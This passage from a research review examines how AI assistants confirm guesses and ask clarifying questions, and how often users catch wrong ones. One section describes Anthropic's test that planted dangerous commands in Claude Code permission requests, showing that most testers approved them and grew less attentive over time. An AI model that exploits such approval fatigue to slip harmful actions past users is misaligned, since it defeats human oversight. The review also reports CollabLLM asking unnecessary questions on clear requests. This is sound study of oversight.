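Corrections often failed as well. The error rate was 43% for a caller's first attempt to correct something, 57% for the second and 63% for the third. People tend to speak louder and more slowly when correcting a machine, and TOOT was worse at recognising exaggerated speech. Typing avoids this problem, but corrections can still have little effect, as with the film recommenders that barely responded to edited profiles.

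Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling in a speech dialog system*, added a third style, final confirmation, in which the system waits until the end to check. Users preferred this style, which interrupted them less, when the conversation contained no errors, but preferred explicit confirmation when there was an error. A designer can't simply follow both preferences, because the system can only estimate in advance the chance that a conversation will contain an error.

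Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, guidance for developers of voice applications, recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would do little harm, and explicit confirmation when confidence is low or the application can't undo the action. It also warns that after an implicit confirmation, users may not notice an error, or may be unsure how to correct it or reluctant to try.

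Explicit confirmation questions may annoy people even when the system is right. A speaker in a talk published by SuperLectures argued that they make the experience worse and gave this as a reason for switching to implicit confirmation. This is a designer's judgement, but it fits with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that people preferred fewer checks in conversations without errors.

These results apply best to checks of the task, such as "two nights, 3 to 5 May", because a caller knows the right answer before the system asks. They apply less well to checks of preferences, since a traveller may not know whether price matters more than location.

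### Reviewing an agent's plan

An agent can restate its whole understanding of a multi-step task by showing the user its plan before acting. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plan, and another could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent went along. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

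Everyone did the same six tasks, three of which started with a flawed plan. The table shows how often the agent got the right result.

| Task | Starting plan | No involvement | Edit the plan | Check the steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and sell currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
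| Set and change alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving the user made no reliable difference on average, but it helped with two tasks. In the trip to Japan, the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and some people caught this when they checked the steps. In the currency task, the plan was flawed because it put both transactions into one main step. The agent could take only one action per main step, so one of the transactions never happened.

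The currency plan is the clearest case of a plausible plan that was wrong. It failed every time for people who couldn't edit it, yet 80% to 89% of them said they trusted it to produce the correct outcome. Being able to edit it helped only about one person in nine. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial, but He and colleagues suggest that they found the plan convincing because it covered both transactions and was neatly laid out. Across the six tasks, neither editing the plan nor checking the steps made people's trust a better guide to whether the agent would succeed.

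The study's measure of misplaced trust is sometimes too strict, because it counts any trust in a flawed plan as a mistake. The flawed credit card plan still worked 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so a person who trusted it was usually right. This objection doesn't apply to the currency plan, which never worked without editing.

Editing also spoiled good plans. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% among people who could only edit the plan. The anchoring experiments offered hardly any evidence on this "right but changed" outcome. Participants deleted steps more than twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have cut details the agent needed. A plan editor gives people many more ways to go wrong than a yes/no question about price, so the 20-point drop is little direct evidence about restatements. But in the Lisbon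 example, restating was never the best option if people spoiled 3% of correct guesses, and this experiment shows that they can spoil considerably more.

People who could edit the plan also reported more mental demand and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans they had edited than others were in plans they had only read.

### Progress reports and interim checks

How much an assistant says while it works affects how people feel about it, even when they have nothing to correct. In *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 employees of a car company used a voice assistant in a mock-up car. In one task, they asked it to navigate to a Mr Bergheim, whose address was in an email, and to add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant acknowledged the request, worked silently and then gave a full answer. The other announced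 its steps and results as it went, such as finding Lukas Bergheim in the contacts and then finding his address. These announcements are implicit confirmations, since a driver who meant a different Bergheim could object before the route was ready.

Both versions took 26 seconds on a shorter task and 45 on a longer one, but people rated the talkative version as faster, by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it slightly more and found it a little less frustrating. The benefits were similar whether participants were only sitting in the car or also doing a simple steering task.

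The experiment can't show whether the updates would help people catch errors, because the requests and responses were scripted and the assistant made no mistakes. The two versions were equally reliable, so the extra trust came from how the assistant communicated rather than how well it did the job. In real use, that trust could lead people to listen less carefully to the updates.

In interviews afterwards, participants said they wanted the assistant to ask when a request was ambiguous, and most wanted it to check before higher-stakes actions such as sending emails. Many were happy for it to choose between fast-food restaurants without checking. They also wanted fewer updates once it had proved reliable. These preferences match the cost-benefit rule well, but Kirmayr and colleagues didn't test an assistant that followed them.

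In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested when an agent should stop for confirmation. Their method estimates the chance that each step will be right, the time a check takes, and the time needed to find an error and redo the work after it. It then works backwards from the last step, placing checks to minimise the expected total time. In a shopping task with eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right, the agent would get every step right only about a third of the time, so a single check at the end would often come too late to save much work.

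Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks placed by this method cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, made little difference when it came in the middle, and added 4.5% when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because people reviewed only the most recent steps. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the interim checks.

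This is a reason for an assistant that works from inferred preferences to check each guess before taking steps that depend on it. If "You care most about price" is wrong, an assistant that has already compared 40 cheap hotels has to start again. But the method assumes that users recognise an error when they reach a check. The participants had clear goals, such as a shopping list, and six of the seven runs they supervised contained a mistake, so they had good reason to look hard. A traveller reviewing a plausible guess about their own taste has no such clear goal to compare it with and no similar reason to look hard for a mistake.

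### Questions with two options

A question can also offer possible answers without saying which one the assistant expects. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions with 180 people. Each person worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or finding a flat, and read a brief for each decision that set three firm requirements. The assistant answered half the participants straight away. It first asked the other half two questions, each with two options and the drawbacks of both, and then followed their choices in its answer.

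Two of the three answers each person received broke one of the requirements. In a task about buying a smart lock, for instance, the brief required installation within a week. A participant who told the assistant they wanted to install the lock themselves might then get a recommendation for one that fit this preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

The questions had several of the benefits designers hope for. People who answered them felt better understood, were more satisfied, and asked for fewer changes based on taste. They also spent less time reading the answer, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81, and accepted more of what they read.

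| Share of answers accepted unchanged | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Answers that broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

Accepting more of the correct answers is a benefit, because those answers now fitted what people had asked for. Whether it outweighs accepting more of the flawed ones depends on how often the assistant makes such mistakes. In the experiment, two answers in three were flawed, which is far more than most people would tolerate, so the problem would be less common in practice.

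Among people who had answered questions, the effect was stronger for the topics they had discussed. They accepted 60% of the assistant's answers and named the mistake in 23% of cases when it concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% and 37% when it concerned something else. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, or that a paragraph that follows their choice may look right to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant followed people's choices on the topics it asked about and picked an option at random on the others.

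Many people also accept text they doubt. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Participants said they had suspected a mistake in 84 cases, but they had accepted the faulty paragraph in 90% of them. Hindsight may have inflated the number of suspicions. Still, the result resembles the choice blindness experiments, in which some people sensed a swap and said nothing.

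These results suggest that a question can make users less careful about the rest of the assistant's work, which the simple rule for checking doesn't take into account. If a restatement has the same effect, a traveller who has just confirmed that price matters most may be less likely to notice that the assistant has booked the wrong weekend. An assistant that has asked about a topic should therefore check its own work on that topic more carefully, as Zheng and colleagues also recommend. General trust in the assistant didn't differ reliably between the two groups, so a developer who only surveyed users about trust could have missed the change in their behaviour.

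Clarifying questions are at least easy to answer in specialist work. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026), healthcare professionals asked questions that an assistant turned into database queries. The assistant asked for clarification after about a quarter of the freely worded questions. Of 42 such exchanges, 36 were resolved in one round and four in several, while the other two broke off because the session ended. This shows that the clinicians could supply the missing information, but not whether they would have done better with a restatement or a list of options.

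### Which features have support

None of these studies ran the experiment most relevant to choosing a format. It would give similar users the same uncertain preference to settle through a yes/no restatement, a set of options or an open question, then compare how many errors remained. Offering options could plausibly make users less likely to go along with the assistant's guess, since "Does price or location matter more to you this time?" doesn't reveal which answer the assistant expects. But the options could also leave out what matters to the traveller, such as a quiet room.

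Most evidence on listing assumptions concerns what users say they want. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewed an agent's work alongside the requirements it had identified and the assumptions it had made. Three participants disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. Others wanted more detail, and two worried that a short list meant something was missing. Several wanted to edit the list and have the agent act on the changes. The disagreements show that a list can reveal wrong guesses, but not what share of them it reveals.

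*Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a system with an editable list of this kind. It asks people about the picture they want and keeps its conclusions in a panel, where they can change one feature without starting again. The researchers think the panel helped users express what they wanted. They also point out that it works as a safeguard only if users recognise a wrong inference, and they may miss one that matches their own assumptions.

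Other recommendations rest on less direct evidence. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) recommends, based on a usability study, that agents keep a light profile of each user and ask about preferences for the task at the start of a session. The study's participants had real problems with agents, but that doesn't establish that asking questions at the start would solve them.

| Feature of the check | Support from experiments | Still only design advice |
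|---|---|---|
| Timing | Interim checks save time when an agent goes wrong early | Asking about preferences at the start of each session |
| Number | Several well-placed checks beat a single one at the end when errors are common; users prefer fewer when nothing goes wrong | Checking less as the assistant proves reliable |
| Specificity | People review a few recent steps faster than a whole task | Listing every assumption the assistant has made |
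| Offered alternatives | Two-option questions make people feel better understood but less careful with the answer | Offering options to reduce anchoring |
| Ease of correction | Callers made longer replies to correct a wrong implicit check than a wrong explicit one; free editing can spoil a good plan | Editable lists of inferred preferences as a way to get more accurate results |

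## Field records and users' own reports

Participants in an experiment usually have to answer the researcher's questions, but people using a website or an assistant can ignore the questions it asks. Records of real use show how often people reply and, occasionally, whether their answers were right.

In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used MovieLens records to test whether asking people what they expect to like gives a recommender information it couldn't get from their behaviour. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site's homepage showed members a film's title and asked whether they had seen it. If they hadn't, it asked how they expected to rate it, from half a star to five stars, and how sure they were. The site showed these prompts 3.0 million times, and members left 98.8% of them unanswered.

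People would probably answer an assistant more often than that, because a traveller who ignores "Is that right for this trip?" doesn't get a hotel, whereas members lost nothing by scrolling past the prompt. The figure is more worrying for implicit confirmation, which, like the prompt, lets people carry on without replying. If the user says nothing, the guess may have been right, or the user may not have read it.

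### Forecasts made without seeing a guess

Members who answered made 26,020 forecasts. For 551 of these, made by 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later, typically after about two months. Chen and colleagues compared these forecasts with the site's own predictions and with three models they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The first, matrix factorisation, describes each member and each film with a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The second uses the member's ratings of the most similar films. The third combines all the other predictions with facts such as the film's age and genre.

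| Source of the forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Similar films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

The last column covers pairs of films that the same member rated differently, for which random guessing would score 50%.

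To explain why members might know more than the models, the researchers treat a rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity with stars + the match between member and film + chance.

With millions of ratings, a model can estimate the first two parts well, but it can learn about the match only from the member's past ratings. The member may also know that the trailer was boring, or that a friend with similar taste loved the film. Members were doing more than repeating a film's reputation. When the researchers removed the first two parts, members' forecasts still had a correlation of 0.63 with what remained, compared with 0.47 for the best model.

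Adding the member's forecast to all the data available to the models cut the mean squared error of the prediction by 26%, but adding that data to the member's forecast alone brought no clear improvement.

In some comparisons, the models did about as well as members or better. They were worse than members at ranking the members' films, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. For ratings made at least 90 days after the forecast, the two main models did better than the member, although only 27 members had enough ratings for that comparison. The models also did slightly better on 238 films that members had rated long before and then reported not having seen. These were mostly old, popular films, and the members were heavy users, so the models had plenty of data. Members' advantage was largest for films with few ratings. Asking is likewise most useful when an assistant has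 little relevant evidence, as when a traveller plans a first family holiday after years of business trips.

For those 238 films, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.67 with ratings that already existed, so the forecasts couldn't have influenced them. This helps to answer the objection that a member who has forecast four stars might later give four stars to be consistent, much as a displayed prediction can pull a rating towards it.

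Selection is harder to rule out, because only 2.1% of the forecasts led to a rating and people mostly watch films they expect to enjoy. Members later rated 10.2% of the films they had forecast at five stars and 0.6% of those they had forecast at one. Members kept their lead when the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of forecast that rarely led to a rating, but this corrects only for recorded differences. The people who answered were also film enthusiasts, who may know their own taste unusually well.

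The results are discouraging for the use of stored preferences. Most members had made earlier forecasts about other films, with a median of 11. Summaries of these forecasts brought no detectable improvement, even when they gave more weight to similar films, and couldn't replace the forecast for the film in question. An assistant that asked about hotels in May may therefore still need to ask about the specific hotels available in September.

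This supports asking people, but not restating a guess to them. The prompt proposed no rating, so members had to produce their own, and these rarely copied the site's prediction. If the prompt had read "We think you'd give this four stars, is that right?", some members would probably have agreed with a number they wouldn't have chosen themselves. MovieLens's predictions were too high by half a star on average, while members' own forecasts were almost unbiased. If members had moved 35% of the way towards the site's prediction, as the joke raters did, their forecasts would have been about 0.2 stars too high. It would also have been harder to separate what members already knew from what the site had just told them.

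### Trouble in ordinary conversations

Each question on MovieLens concerns one film, but a request to an assistant can be vague in many ways at once. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. The conversations came from the ordinary chat website, not Anthropic's coding agents. To protect privacy, Anthropic had a language model label them and gave the Stanford researchers only totals for groups of conversations.

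The researchers define friction as anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, and they found it in 49.7% of the conversations.

| Source | Share of conversations with friction |
|---|---|
| A vague request that the model then misinterpreted | 42.0% |
| The model alone, mostly because it lacked an ability or made something up | 38.6% |
| The user alone, almost always through a vague request | 19.4% |

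By this count, a wrong interpretation of a vague request caused trouble in about 21% of all conversations. Vague requests played some part in about 30%. Guessing what users want is therefore a common source of trouble, though the table doesn't separate misunderstood preferences from misunderstood tasks.

It is also hard to say how many of these conversations a question would have improved. The definition of friction includes rounds of clarification, so a sensible question from the assistant could itself have been counted as friction. The count probably also misses many wrong guesses that users never noticed, since a traveller who is happy with the wrong guesthouse doesn't complain. And the labels may not be accurate enough to justify reporting the results to decimal places. The researchers checked each label against their own judgement on ten conversations from another dataset. Agreement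 started at 56%, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100% on those same ten.

Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Most often they did so directly, such as by correcting the model or supplying what was missing (49.7%). In another 22.3% they reworded or repeated the request. Some left the problem to the assistant, for instance by choosing "no preference" when it offered options.

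Direct repairs led to clarification, progress or learning 61.8% of the time, and attempts to check for a misunderstanding, such as clarifying questions, did so 67.1% of the time. Rewording worked less well. This may be because a correction identifies which part of the model's guess was wrong, while a reworded request leaves it to guess again. But people who can say exactly what went wrong may also have had easier problems, and the labels record how the conversation went, not whether the user got the right result.

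To calculate a detection rate from such records, a researcher would first have to find the restatements, and the people or models labelling conversations may not agree on what counts as one. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, report agreement on many features of assistants' replies using kappa, which is 0 when labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.81 for acknowledging a correction and 0.70 for asking a clarifying question, but only 0.22 for the assistant stating its interpretation. The labels for stated interpretations matched 96% of the time, but almost all of those matches were on replies that clearly contained none, and chance alone would have produced about 95% agreement.

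### How often agents ask and users approve

Coding agents leave better records because the software logs each time the agent stops and each time the user approves an action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

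Claude sorted the reasons for these stops into groups, of which the five most common were:

- offering a choice between approaches (35%);
- gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%);
- clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%);
- asking for passwords or other access (12%);
- getting approval before acting (11%).

Explicit confirmation, the closest match for the last group, was therefore much less common than offering options. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may still have stopped at the wrong moments. When users interrupted Claude, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that it sometimes carried on when a question would have helped.

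As users gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions in advance and interrupted more often while it was working. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. This resembles a shift from explicit to implicit confirmation, although a programmer can often undo a change more easily than a traveller can cancel a hotel booking. The figures compare people with different amounts of experience, so part of the change may reflect who keeps using the product.

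Cursor's rival coding tool has a mode that interrupts people even less. A classifier reviews risky actions, and only about 7% of chats in that mode include an interruption.

When agents do ask for permission, users nearly always give it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action. One might conclude that the agent almost always proposes something the user wants. But if users reject only bad proposals,

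approval rate = 1 − (share of bad proposals × detection rate).

An approval rate of 97% therefore fits very different situations.

| Share of bad proposals that users catch | Share of proposals that are bad |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 13.6% | 22% |

The last row uses a detection rate that Anthropic measured. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. This doesn't mean that 22% of Claude Code's real proposals are bad, since ordinary mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the planted ones, and users also reject safe commands. But nobody can work out the share of bad proposals from the approval rate alone, or the share of bad restatements from a log in which users accept 97% of them.

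Testers also seemed to become less attentive during a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. It matters because the cost-benefit rule treats the detection rate as fixed. In the Lisbon example, restating the guess required a detection rate of at least about 8%, so 17% would justify it but 5% wouldn't. An assistant that asks about everything could therefore make users too inattentive for its important questions to help.

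These figures warrant some caution. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which caught 89% of the same planted commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, although they knew they were being evaluated. More importantly, the figures cover permission to run commands rather than preferences, and people may check a claim about their own tastes more carefully.

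Users are much less compliant when Claude Code shows them a plan, and they reject 39% of plans. A plan is closer to a restatement than a permission request is, because it sets out what the agent thinks the user wants done. Plans also appear less often. The high rejection rate suggests that people engage with some checks, but it doesn't give the detection rate either. Users may reject a sound plan because they have thought of something better, and they may accept a flawed one because it looks thorough, as most people did with the currency plan in He and colleagues' experiment.

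### What developers ask of their models

The companies' written rules leave most of these judgements to the model. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines in an early-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The October 2025 version gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about the user's goals, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The October 2026 revision is more specific about when to ask.

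In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". By that approach, Claude would weigh the situation when deciding whether to ask a question, rather than apply a threshold. Anthropic addresses training more directly in its study of agents, where it writes, "we train Claude to ask clarifying questions when facing ambiguous tasks".

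Both companies therefore want their models to ask questions sometimes, and OpenAI also wants its models to state their assumptions. The terms "as appropriate" and "ambiguous" don't specify whether the assistant should restate its guess about the Lisbon hotel or ask an open question.

### What users say they want

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found that people may not know when they want help and questions, so letting users decide how often the assistant should ask may not work well.

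One study used 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort needed to write a reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the email was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft the reply. They then ranked the four features by how much each mattered.

Effort correlated most strongly with people's choices (rank correlation 0.60), while urgency showed no correlation overall. Yet people themselves ranked urgency first. They mentioned it in 20% of the reasons they gave straight after a choice, but in 66% of their reflections at the end.

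The researchers call this a complete inversion, which is too strong. Urgency ranked only slightly above effort, with an average rank of 2.06 against 2.18, where 1 would mean that everyone put it first. Urgency may also have mattered in some situations and not others, since people were keener on help with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones. Relying on people's rankings also made predictions only modestly less accurate. A rule based on the rankings predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 58.9% for a rule that weighted the features equally and 61.3% for one based on the choices themselves. That last rule probably had an advantage because its weights came from choices made in the same study. All the choices were hypothetical, so none of this shows when people accept help with real emails.

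Even so, the study points to a problem that more attention wouldn't solve. Suppose an assistant says, "You mostly want help when you're in a hurry, is that right?" A user could read this carefully, sincerely agree and still be wrong about what drives their choices. If they corrected the assistant instead, the correction could be wrong in the same way.

The MovieLens members, by contrast, predicted their own ratings well. They were forecasting their reaction to a particular film, while the email users were explaining a pattern across many choices, and people may be better at the first task. If so, an assistant would learn more by asking "How would you feel about this guesthouse, half an hour from the centre?" than by asking whether price matters most. The two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this, but it fits the practice in expert elicitation of showing people what their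 judgements imply.

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) looks at how people feel about being asked. The paper's system, Ditto, builds small interactive pages, such as a trip planner, and marks decisions the user might want to change. A mark can be a question, a set of alternatives or an assumed value the user can edit, such as a weekly budget. Twelve people used it for three tasks each and acted on 42% of the 330 marks they saw.

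People said that 63% of the preferences they rated had emerged from seeing a mark, rather than being on their minds already. When they expressed a preference through a mark, they picked one of the alternatives the system offered 79% of the time. The marks may have helped people discover what they wanted, or people may have settled for what was on offer. Their reports can't show which happened, because a preference formed in response to a suggestion feels like one's own in both cases.

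People rated the marks they ignored almost exactly as welcome as the ones they acted on (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some liked being able to confirm that the existing design was good enough. A developer who treated every ignored question as an annoyance would therefore remove some that people valued. One participant wanted "better questions, not more questions".

Kim and colleagues concluded that how welcome people find questions depends more on the person than on the task. Differences between people accounted for 43% of the variation, and differences between tasks for 4%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because with 12 people, three tasks and 36 sessions, chance alone would produce about 31% and 6% on average. Better evidence is that people who welcomed questions in their first two sessions tended to welcome them in the third.

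Three of the participants then used Ditto for their own projects over three or four days, while the system built a profile of how each liked to be asked. The profile included how often questions appeared, how noticeable they were and how strongly they pressed for an answer. In interviews afterwards, all three said they would rather adjust these with sliders than choose between types of question. They wanted one profile for everything, with small changes for particular tasks. One wanted more questions for research and personal data, and fewer when he wanted the system to decide.

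Sliders like these are a sensible use of self-reports, since people are the best judges of whether a question annoyed them and how much control they want. But people can't report how many wrong guesses they failed to notice, and their satisfaction doesn't show whether the assistant made better choices. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the resulting pages worked better, or compare Ditto with a system that asked nothing. Developers who offer such a slider would still need to measure how often users catch wrong guesses at each setting, because a user who asks for more questions may not read them all.

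## Training assistants with simulated and real users

A slider can change how often an assistant asks questions, but whether they are worth answering depends largely on training. Developers train assistants partly on ratings of single replies. A rater, either a person or another model, sees a request with two possible replies and picks the better one. Suppose the request is for a hotel in Lisbon. One reply recommends a guesthouse and gives reasons, and the other asks whether price or location matters more. The first is a finished answer, while the question would only help two messages later, when the assistant recommends a hotel that suits the user. The rater never sees those later messages, so the rating can't take that benefit into account.

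Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why language models so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer that. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this could happen. A simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asks about the user's requirements first. A language model rated the code as more helpful, although it was wrong. Both replies scored zero for correctness, since the second contained no code. The question scored far higher than the code only when the researchers took into account how the conversation would continue.

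### Rewards that look past the next reply

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, published an early method for rewarding questions by their results. It works like this:

1. GPT-4 invents a person and, knowing everything about them, writes an ideal answer to a request such as how to prepare for a job interview.
2. A small model, Mistral-7B, sees only the request and asks up to three questions. A larger one, Mixtral, plays the person and replies.
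3. The researchers simulate ten conversations for each person and request, and keep the one that makes the ideal answer most probable.
4. They train the small model on its questions from the best conversations and on the answers it gives after them, then repeat the process.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. When weaker models played the person, the figure was 65% with one and peaked at 62% with another. No real people took part, and GPT-4 invented the people, wrote the ideal answers and judged the results. Some of the ideal answers are odd. One gives interview advice to an invented astrophysicist who receives mysterious letters, and it compares unexpected interview questions to those letters. A real applicant might not want an assistant to work in everything it knows about them.

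Andukuri and colleagues also tried training the model directly on the ideal answers. The model then began to make things up, because those answers contained personal details that hadn't come up in the conversation. Similarly, an assistant trained on restatements written by someone who had seen the user's profile could learn to confidently state preferences that it couldn't have inferred from the conversation.

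Zhang and colleagues moved the rater's choice to later in the conversation. The rater answers the assistant's question, sees the final answer, and then decides whether asking was better than answering straight away. Their experiments simulated the raters using ambiguous factual questions for which human annotators had found several acceptable answers, treating each answer as the one a different user wanted. The response that satisfied the most users won, and ties went to the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

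The table shows how well the final answers matched the intended ones, on a scale from 0 to 100 (the F1 score).

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer straight away | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, with no training on preferences | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, trained on the final answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
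| Choose whether to ask, trained on the final answers | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Single-reply ratings improved Llama 2's clarifying questions but did little for the other two models, while judging questions by the final answers helped all three. This supports the researchers' explanation, at least for choosing between questions. Deciding whether to ask was harder. The Llama 2 version agreed with human labels of which user questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate of asking.

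The scores for asking are probably too high, because the simulated user already knew the answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but a reply could still include a hint. A real user who wants to know who played Santa in a film can't give hints about the actor. Such hints may be why asking also helped with unambiguous questions, raising Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3.

### CollabLLM and its real users

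CollabLLM extends the idea to longer conversations. For each candidate reply, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal, and the system simulates the next few messages. The reward for the reply is the average, over these simulated continuations, of

task success − penalty for length + interactivity,

where a language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. The length penalty stands in for the user's time, and it grows with the amount of text up to a limit of 1.

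The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask clarifying questions. The trained model was more accurate on difficult mathematics problems (16.5% against 12.5%), solved more programming tasks (13% against 11%), and produced documents closer to the target text (36.8 against 35.0 on a similarity measure). These gains are modest in absolute terms. The average gain in interactivity was much larger, at 46%, but the training had rewarded interactivity directly.

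Of the methods described here for training assistants to ask questions, only CollabLLM was also tested with real people. In the test, 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants, over at least eight turns. People using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and finished 10.4% faster than those using the untrained model. They also finished 15.6% faster than people using an assistant that was only instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One user of the untrained model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". CollabLLM's users had complaints too, including that it asked for information they had already given. Participants rated their own documents, so the study is better evidence that people liked working this way than that the assistant understood them.

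CollabLLM also learned to ask when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. If failing to ask and asking unnecessarily are equally bad, the training helps only when more than about a third of questions are ambiguous.

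### Learning from a teacher who knows the preferences

Patel and colleagues used a method called Reflection-DPO to fine-tune the policy that satisfied 43% of new people's preferences in the simulated kitchen. They gave a "teacher" model the person's full list of preferences and had it choose the next action. A "student" model had to learn from these choices without seeing the list.

A student trained only to copy the teacher's actions doesn't learn the reasons for them. If the teacher puts almonds on the cereal, the student might learn to give everyone almonds. So the student proposes a question that would have helped it predict the teacher's action, such as which toppings the person likes. The researchers keep the question for training if it raises the student's probability of choosing that action by more than a set amount. When they trained the student on the teacher's actions alone, it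 asked about one question per task and satisfied only 16.5% of preferences, fewer than a model that never asked.

The training used only simulated users and didn't penalise questions, which helps explain why the student asked so many more than REVOIR. Simulated users never tire of questions, so a developer has to add a penalty to the reward for taking up the user's time, as CollabLLM does.

### Preferences written as rules

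*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, May 2026) describes CLIPR, a method that writes down what it learns about each user without changing the model. CLIPR starts with some example requests, such as fetching a drink, and the options available for each. A language model looks for differences between the options that could matter to the user, such as hot or cold, and asks about them. It then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold."

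CLIPR tracks how often users accept its choices. If acceptance falls unusually far below its average, the model can ask another question and propose a change to the rules. It adopts the change only if the new rules do at least as well on the choices it has already made. This protects good rules from a careless or misleading reply. In tests with a simulated user who deliberately gave false answers, CLIPR rejected 25 of 33 proposed changes. The safeguard relies on preferences being stable, though, so it could reject a correct update from someone whose tastes had changed.

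Thirty people aged 18 to 30 tried CLIPR and two alternatives. Each answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences, and the researchers tested the resulting assistant on 55 ambiguous requests. Of the alternatives, GATE kept the conversation as it was, and CIPHER learned from corrections to its choices.

| Share of choices that matched the preferences | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
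| Requests like the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Unfamiliar requests | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

Writing rules clearly helped with familiar requests, but on unfamiliar ones CLIPR's lead over GATE was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also found that CLIPR took less effort and was less frustrating.

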